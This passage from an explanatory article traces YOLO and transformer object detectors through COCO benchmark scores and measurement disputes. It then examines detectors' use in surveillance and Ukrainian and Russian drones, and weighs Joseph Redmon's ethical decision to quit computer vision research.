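By then YOLO had strong single-stage rivals. SSD, from 2016, also predicted boxes from several feature maps. RetinaNet, from 2017, addressed a problem common to all these detectors: almost every box they score is background, and the many easy cases dominate the loss. Its focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A background box at p = 0.99 then counts ten thousand times less than before, but a doubtful one at p = 0.5 only four times less. Redmon and Farhadi list these scores on COCO:

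| Detector | COCO AP | AP50 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.6% | 44.0% | 19.2% |
| SSD, ResNet-101 | 31.2% | 50.4% | 33.3% |
| YOLOv3, 608 pixels | 33.0% | 57.9% | 34.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 with feature pyramid | 36.2% | 59.1% | 39.0% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 with feature pyramid | 39.1% | 59.1% | 42.3% |
| RetinaNet, ResNeXt-101 with feature pyramid | 40.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |

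RetinaNet beat Faster R-CNN by almost 3 points with the same type of backbone, which suggests that Ren and colleagues' particular single-stage design caused the accuracy loss they saw when they removed the proposal stage. However, RetinaNet's focal loss lowered YOLOv3's mAP by about 2 points.

YOLOv3's advantage was speed. It took 51 milliseconds per image, while a RetinaNet with nearly the same AP50 (57.5%) took 198. At that speed, YOLOv3 processed about 20 images a second, below the first YOLO paper's threshold for real time. With images of 320 by 320 pixels, it took 22 milliseconds, but its COCO AP fell to 28.2%.

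### The dispute over the COCO score

YOLOv3 trails the best RetinaNet in the table by 3.2 points on AP50 and 7.8 on COCO AP. In the YOLOv3 paper, Redmon argued that COCO AP measures the wrong thing. COCO's creators had introduced this stricter score without justifying it. People struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from 0.5 by eye, so Redmon questioned how much such differences matter. Rewarding tighter boxes also gives less weight to classification, although a wrong label is far more noticeable than a slightly shifted box.

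He also objected to mAP itself, which ranks the boxes of each class separately. A detector can label a dog as both "dog" and "cat" without lowering its score, as long as the false "cat" box ranks below every correct one. He proposed ranking all classes together, or computing AP for each image and averaging the results. In a reply to critics added to the paper, he admitted that he had been looking for a way to justify a middling result and had "lashed out at the COCO metrics a little bit".

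There is a good case for the stricter score. VOC used a loose threshold because its boxes were inexact, but as Redmon conceded, that reason may not apply to COCO's traced outlines. Position errors that pass at 0.5 matter when a robot arm has to grasp a cup, though they may not when counting zebras. People's difficulty in judging IoU by eye is irrelevant when another program uses the box. Redmon's criticism of separate rankings is stronger, but it applies equally to AP50, the score he preferred.

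### YOLO after Redmon

Redmon had stopped this work by early 2020, but others kept using the YOLO name. In April 2020, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released YOLOv4. Much of its improvement came from training methods that add no computation when the detector runs. One of them, mosaic augmentation, pastes four training images into one, so objects appear smaller and in unfamiliar surroundings. YOLOv4 reached a COCO AP of 43.5%.

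Less than two months later Glenn Jocher's company, Ultralytics, released YOLOv5 as code without a paper. Critics said the number was misleading because YOLOv5 was not a successor to YOLOv4, and Bochkovskiy disputed early comparisons between the two. No one controlled the name, and unconnected companies and universities have since released their own numbered versions, so a higher number does not mean a better detector. *YOLOv14* (2026) reports a COCO AP of 56.5% for its largest model at 90 images a second on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. Two months earlier, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had reported 56.9% in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, at about 85 images a second, also on a T4.

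Later versions share several ideas, such as dropping the anchors. In an anchor-free detector such as YOLOv8, each position on the feature map predicts its distances to the four sides of the box, so no one has to choose reference shapes. YOLOv8 and several later versions predict each distance as probabilities over 16 values, from 0 to 15 steps. The maximum of 15 steps is 480 pixels on the coarsest feature map, which can cut off large objects in high-resolution images. YOLO26 predicts the distance directly. In a controlled comparison by Jocher and colleagues, this change raised COCO AP by 0.3 points at 640 pixels and by 1.3 points at 1,280.

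YOLO26 also addresses a new form of the old problem with small objects. During training, a position can learn to detect an object only if it lies inside the object's box, and the finest grid has one position every 8 pixels. A smaller object may contain no positions, and then the network learns nothing from it. When selecting positions, YOLO26 treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long, but it still trains them to predict the true box. This raised AP for small objects from 29.0% to 29.6% in a test on an earlier version.

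YOLOv10 makes NMS unnecessary by training two sets of output layers. The first assigns several positions to each object, which gives the network more examples to learn from. The second assigns exactly one, so it learns to give a single box per object, and the detector needs only this set after training. YOLOv10 gives both sets equal weight throughout training. YOLO26 starts with weights of 0.8 for the first set and 0.2 for the second and gradually shifts them to 0.1 and 0.9, which added 0.3 points in a test. The largest YOLO26 still scores higher with the first set and NMS (57.5%) than without NMS (56.9%).

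Some versions also use attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind large language models. Attention lets every position draw on every other, with learned weights, whereas a convolution combines neighbouring positions. It takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of positions. A 640-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches has 1,600 patches and 2.56 million pairs, and doubling the image's sides multiplies the pairs by 16. YOLOv12, from 2025, saves time by computing attention within separate areas of the feature map. Its largest model has a reported COCO AP of 55.2%.

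### Transformer detectors

DETR ("detection transformer"), which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, needs neither anchors nor NMS. It starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. The model uses attention to update each query with information from the image and the other queries, then predicts one box and class, or "no object", from each query.

Training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairs with the lowest total error in class and position. Suppose an image contains two cars. Prediction A has an error of 0.2 for the first car and 0.3 for the second, while prediction B has errors of 0.4 and 0.9. Pairing A with the first car and B with the second gives a total of 1.1. The training program instead pairs A with the second car and B with the first, for a total of 0.7. It trains every other prediction to output "no object", even if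 that prediction fits one of the cars well. The network thus learns to avoid duplicates, so it doesn't need to delete boxes just because they overlap, which could remove a second, half-hidden car.

The first DETR was slow to train. *Don't let the information slip away* (2026) lists 500 passes through the training images for a version that scored 43.3% on COCO. It lists 72 for the later RT-DETRv2, which scored 49.9% with a smaller backbone. Deformable DETR sped up training by having each query sample a few points of the image instead of all of them. One variant also took its starting boxes from the highest-scoring positions on the feature map, much like R-CNN's region proposals. *DINO* (2022) describes the first DETR-style detector to lead the COCO leaderboard, with a score of 63.3%.

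The largest transformer detectors also did better than later YOLO versions on unfamiliar kinds of images, although the first YOLO had done well on Picasso's paintings. *COCO-O* (2023) tested detectors on COCO's classes in images unlike those in COCO. YOLOv6-L6 fell from ninth place on COCO to eighteenth on the new images, where it scored 32.5%. DINO had scored only slightly higher than YOLOv6-L6 on COCO (58.5% in the version tested) but reached 42.1% on the new images. However, DINO had extra training data and YOLOv6-L6 did not, so the difference may not be due to their designs. YOLOv6-L6 was also much faster, processing 26 images a second to DINO's 1.8.

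### Present scores

Transformer detectors now also run in real time. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) started from a transformer backbone that had already learned general features from a huge collection of images. They randomly varied the image size, the number of queries and other settings at each training step, so a single training run produced thousands of usable detectors with different speeds. The largest has 126.9 million parameters (learned weights) and scores 60.1% on COCO at 17.2 milliseconds per image on a T4, or about 58 images a second. Robinson and colleagues believe it was the first real-time detector to pass 60%.

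Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GTR*, came close with a much smaller network. GTR replaces full attention with a running summary that it updates as it scans across the image, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Feng and colleagues timed four recent detectors on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a much faster processor than the T4. The accuracy figures for the other three come from their developers:

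| Detector | COCO AP | Parameters | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-X | 59.4% | 46.5 million | 2.1 ms |
| RF-DETR-X | 58.6% | 126 million | 3.2 ms |
| ECDet-X | 57.9% | 49 million | 3.0 ms |
| YOLO26-X, without NMS | 56.9% | 55 million | 3.1 ms |

Much of GTR's lead comes from its training data. Feng and colleagues first trained it on Objects365, another large detection dataset, and without that step it scored 56.2%. ECDet, from *EdgeCrafter* (2026), reached its score without Objects365. For both GTR and ECDet, a small network was also trained to imitate the features of a large pretrained transformer.

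Small differences in such tables can be misleading. Robinson and colleagues found that published timings for YOLO models often leave out NMS, and that graphics processors slow down when they overheat. Developers also tend to measure speed with numbers rounded to 16 bits but accuracy with 32-bit numbers. When Robinson and colleagues used the same 16-bit model for both, the medium YOLO11 scored 48.3% instead of the reported 51.5%.

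Developers may also have tuned their detectors too closely to COCO, partly because they often choose settings and report results on the same 5,000 validation images. D-FINE, a real-time relative of DETR, beats the older RT-DETR by 6 points on COCO but by an average of only 1 point on a collection of 100 other datasets. On that collection, the medium RF-DETR scored 61.7% and the medium YOLO11 scored 57.0%, although Roboflow built both RF-DETR and the collection.

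YOLO still suits cheap hardware. The smallest YOLO26 has 2.4 million parameters, scores 40.9% with NMS and takes 39 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. Jocher and colleagues say the YOLO family is still the most widely deployed in industry. They have a commercial interest in the claim, but YOLO is easy to run on many kinds of device because it relies on standard operations.

The best detectors score about 66% when speed is not limited. *DINOv3* (2025), which is unrelated to the DINO detector, reports 66.1% for a detector with about 100 million parameters on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone. The detector gets this score by combining predictions from several versions of each image, and scores 65.6% with a single version. Co-DETR, a much smaller transformer detector from 2023, had already reached 66.0% on COCO's test images, according to *DoorDet* (2025). The top score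 has hardly moved since 2023, while real-time detectors have come within about 6 points of it.

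## Surveillance, weapons and Redmon's decision to stop

PASCAL VOC and COCO both include "person" among their classes, so a detector trained on either dataset learns to find people as well as dogs and cars. This is useful for driverless cars, but also for police forces and armies. It is harder to establish which detectors police forces and armies use. The best evidence would be a system in service known to run a specific R-CNN or YOLO model. A research prototype built on a named model shows only that a use is possible. Officials and journalists do report systems in service, but they mostly describe them as "AI" or "computer vision" without naming the model.

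### Surveillance

In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that traced computer vision research into patents. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from the CVPR conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers, according to the publisher's press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* Redmon presented YOLO at CVPR in 2016. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

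The group read that sample by hand, partly because papers often call people "objects". Co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. That can happen even if researchers don't intend to hide anything, because "object" is the general term in detection for whatever is in a bounding box, whether a person or a dining table.

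These figures are good evidence that vision research is largely about people and that surveillance patents draw on it, but they do not measure how much surveillance takes place. A company can patent a system and never build it, and a citation does not show how much the patent relies on the paper. "Data about humans" also includes the data a car uses to brake for pedestrians. Part of the fivefold rise must come from the growth of the conference, which accepted far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

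*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian volunteers collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads in 2022 and trained models to recognise Russian military vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, the cameras lost most of their value. The team, called Avengers and by then part of the defence ministry, switched to drone video, where objects vary more in size and the viewpoint keeps changing. It found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single general one. Its software ranks live feeds so analysts can watch the busiest first, and searches poor footage for small objects that people miss. The report does not name the detector the team used.

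Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that Avengers' system now finds 70% of the enemy equipment in its video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The 70% figure measures recall, and the ministry gives no figure for precision, so readers can't tell how often the system wrongly marks other objects, such as tractors, as enemy equipment.

### Weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a good place to look for detectors in weapons because Ukraine publishes much of what it finds in Russian wreckage and advertises many of its own systems. The closest evidence of a named model in service is a general statement in China Aviation News (中国航空报). Its article on open-source software and commercial hardware in the war's drones, *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”* (2026), reports that both sides' newer AI drones recognise targets mainly with lightweight detectors such as YOLO. The article supports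 its account of the hardware with boards from particular drones, including an Nvidia computer in a Russian Geran and a Raspberry Pi in a Ukrainian FP-2, but gives no comparable proof of the software in any one drone. Software is harder to identify than circuit boards, which can survive a crash and often carry the maker's name. CSIS also found that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it.

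Video from the drones also does not reliably show whether they use AI. EDR Magazine notes in *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* that analysts assume a drone uses AI when its footage shows a bounding box around a vehicle. But the same box can come from a simpler tracking program that follows whatever patch of the image the pilot has picked.

Named models are easier to find in research. For a bachelor's thesis in Kyiv, *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, Solovei (2025) trained YOLOv8-nano, a very small version of YOLO, to detect tanks, armoured vehicles and other military objects from a drone. The standard model, trained on COCO, scored an AP50 of 30.5% on Solovei's test data, which is unsurprising, since COCO has no class for tanks. Further training raised the AP50 to 73.6% and the score on the stricter COCO measure from 16.9% to 51.2%. Solovei also tried the detector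 on combat footage, but the thesis abstract does not mention any use at the front.

Solovei added civilians and civilian vehicles to the training data to address ethical concerns. A detector with a class for civilians can at least alert an operator to their presence. The rest of the system determines what the drone does next, and a score averaged over classes does not show how often the detector mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

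Most evidence about weapons in service comes from officials who don't name a model. In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision that its forces already use to strike targets, and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such software. Its count of systems is not limited to detectors, because its description of AI also includes navigation software that compares the ground with a stored map. The count also doesn't show how many drones carry each system. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

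The ministry also says that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. In one common type of system, according to CSIS, the pilot makes that decision by finding a target on the video feed and switching on the lock. The onboard software then tracks the target and flies the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS estimates that 10 to 20% of strikes succeed without such guidance and 70 to 80% with it, which is a large part of its appeal. But if the link fails after the lock, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian has walked up to the target.

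CSIS concluded in March 2025 that fully autonomous systems were not yet on the battlefield. Stepanenko (2025) took a similar view that June in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War. Both judgements are now old, and later claims suggested otherwise. A week after Stepanenko's report, Hubina (2025) wrote in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone searches for and selects targets by itself. In July 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that a Russian Molniya drone that had hit a Ukrainian site carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

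These claims come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering the Molniya by radio, but the drone could have been flying to a place its crew had chosen before launch. Still, the trend is toward less human control. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

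### Free code and cheap hardware

Redmon and his co-authors made YOLO easy to reuse. They state in the first paper that they released all their training and testing code and a variety of trained models. The trained models probably matter more than the code, because others can fine-tune them, as Solovei, an undergraduate, did to detect tanks.

Arms companies work the same way on a larger scale. The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free open-source models. Engineers retrain these models on classified footage, sometimes for one sector of the front or one type of drone. The training data is therefore the valuable secret, since anyone can download the original models.

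The computers are cheap too. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Russian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a palm-sized computer for running neural networks. *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoglu, 2025) describes reports of one in a new version of the Shahed attack drone. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*) that the company sells these modules to students, developers and startups, did not design them for military use and does not offer them in Russia.

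The software licences do little to limit military use. Redmon put Darknet, the program that runs his versions of YOLO, in the public domain and told users to do whatever they wanted with it. Ultralytics releases its versions under the AGPL, which requires anyone who passes on software built from the code to give recipients the source code under the same terms. Ultralytics also sells a commercial licence to companies that want to avoid this requirement. Under the AGPL, a drone maker would have to give its source code to an army that bought the drone, but the licence would not limit how the army used the drone. This is normal for open-source software, whose standard definition forbids licences that exclude a field of use.

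A licence that banned weapons would let the author sue a company in a country with working courts, but it would hardly stop an army at war. Export controls cover the Jetson modules, which have to cross a border, but Russia still obtained them.

### Redmon's departure

Military money helped pay for YOLO from the beginning. The first paper acknowledges a grant from the US Office of Naval Research and support from the National Science Foundation and an Allen Distinguished Investigator Award. The naval office also funds basic research, so the grant doesn't imply that the Navy had ordered a targeting system. In the 2018 YOLOv3 paper, Redmon named the same office and Google as his funders in a footnote to a joke about the military.

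In the closing section of the YOLOv3 paper, Redmon and Farhadi ask what people will do with detectors now that they have them. They write sarcastically that many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook, so at least nobody will use the technology to harvest personal information, then pretend to realize that this is exactly what it is for. They also mock the military, the other big funder, as having never killed lots of people with new technology. They hope that most users are doing harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park or tracking a cat around the house. More seriously, they argue that researchers have a duty to consider the harm their work may be doing and to look for ways to reduce it. Redmon discussed the subject for a general audience in a TEDx talk the same year.

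In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research, during an argument on Twitter about NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. NeurIPS had just asked authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. As Synced reported in *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, Maria Skoularidou, a PhD student at Cambridge, suggested that writing such a statement might lead some authors to decide a paper was not worth submitting. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, asked her for an example.

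Redmon wrote that he had enjoyed computer vision research but had given it up because its military applications and the privacy concerns "became impossible to ignore". He was embarrassed to have once believed that science was apolitical and that research was good whatever its subject.

Grosse replied that predicting the effects of AI on society is difficult and should be left to specialists. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" to say that researchers need not think about the effects of their work because this is hard and others can do it. Grosse's argument is reasonable for basic research, where the uses may be decades away and an author is unlikely to guess them well. It applies less well to YOLO, because by 2018 Redmon was already writing about questionable uses of computer vision that were under way, and he knew who was paying for the research.

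NeurIPS required the separate impact section for only one year. In 2021 it moved the question into a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper.

Redmon has since worked with images again, as a co-author of OlmoEarth, a model for satellite and other Earth data that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025. It is unclear from this whether he has changed his mind about the research he gave up.

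### Was he right to stop?

Redmon gave his reasons in a few short posts, never as a formal argument. A reconstruction might run:

1. Research on object detection enables serious harm through weapons and surveillance.
2. A researcher who publishes a detector cannot control how others use it.
3. The benefits of the research do not outweigh the harm.
4. People should not continue work whose harms they cannot control and whose benefits do not outweigh them.
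5. Redmon should therefore stop.

The evidence from Ukraine supports the second premise better than anything available in 2020. The third premise is the weakest. The closest statement to it in Synced's account is Redmon's remark that facial recognition has more downside than upside. Facial recognition is a narrower technology that identifies a particular person, while detection only establishes that some person is there. Detection also has a much wider range of harmless uses, so a judgement about facial recognition does not automatically apply to it.

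Some people on Twitter suggested that Redmon limit himself to beneficial areas such as medical imaging. This would work for a dataset of tumours, which is of no use for finding tanks, but less well for a new detection method. Others could retrain it on military images, as Solovei retrained a model first trained on everyday photographs. To avoid military use, Redmon would have had to choose problems whose solutions have no military use, which rules out general detectors like the one that made him known.

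People also disagree about which uses are harmful. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want unmanned systems to replace soldiers because Russia has far more people to send into battle. They see a drone that hits a tank despite jamming as a benefit. Someone who accepts this could still object to the same software in an invader's drones, but a public release gives it to both armies. Redmon made his statement two years before Russia's full-scale invasion and did not address defence against an invasion.

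Another objection is that stopping achieves nothing, because others will do the work anyway and the same harm will follow. Other researchers released YOLOv4, a much more accurate version, about two months after Redmon's statement. This is good evidence that he was replaceable in 2020. It is weaker evidence that he was replaceable in 2015, because YOLOv4 built on code he had already released, though the rival detector SSD, which appeared soon after the first YOLO, is some evidence that he was. But if Redmon was replaceable, the world also lost little of the benefit of his work when he left, so the objection weakens the case for staying as much as the case for stopping.

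The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. If only consequences count, George should accept, because he would do the work more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, as distinct from what others do if they refuse. On this view, Redmon could reasonably decline to help build targeting systems even if his refusal saved no one. A weakness of this view is that it justifies refusing to take part without showing that the refusal makes anyone else better off.

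Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, argued that Redmon should have stayed and used his standing in the field to raise awareness. Redmon had tried a version of this by putting his warning at the end of a widely read paper and continuing to work for a time, but the field carried on much as before. Leaving also drew attention, including Synced's article, but a researcher can leave only once and then no longer reviews the field's papers or trains its students. One case cannot show whether staying or leaving has more influence.

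Redmon answered the replaceability argument by saying that facial recognition would not be developed if enough researchers thought about its broader impact. On this view, one person's refusal matters mainly as a step toward a norm that many follow. Birhane made a related case after the *Nature* study, telling Trinity College Dublin that vision researchers could exercise a right to conscientious objection and collectively protest and cancel surveillance projects. She also suggested that they study the ethics of computer vision, educate the public or campaign for change, most of which they can do without leaving the field.

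Many people would have to follow a norm of this kind for it to work, because many groups now develop YOLO, and engineers in a country under attack have strong reasons to ignore a boycott. Such a norm is more likely to work when a project needs scarce specialists or the cooperation of a few large institutions. Trinity College Dublin lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions whose research contributed most to surveillance, and researchers there could put pressure on their employers. But once the code and weights for a detector are public, others can use it without the cooperation of these institutions.
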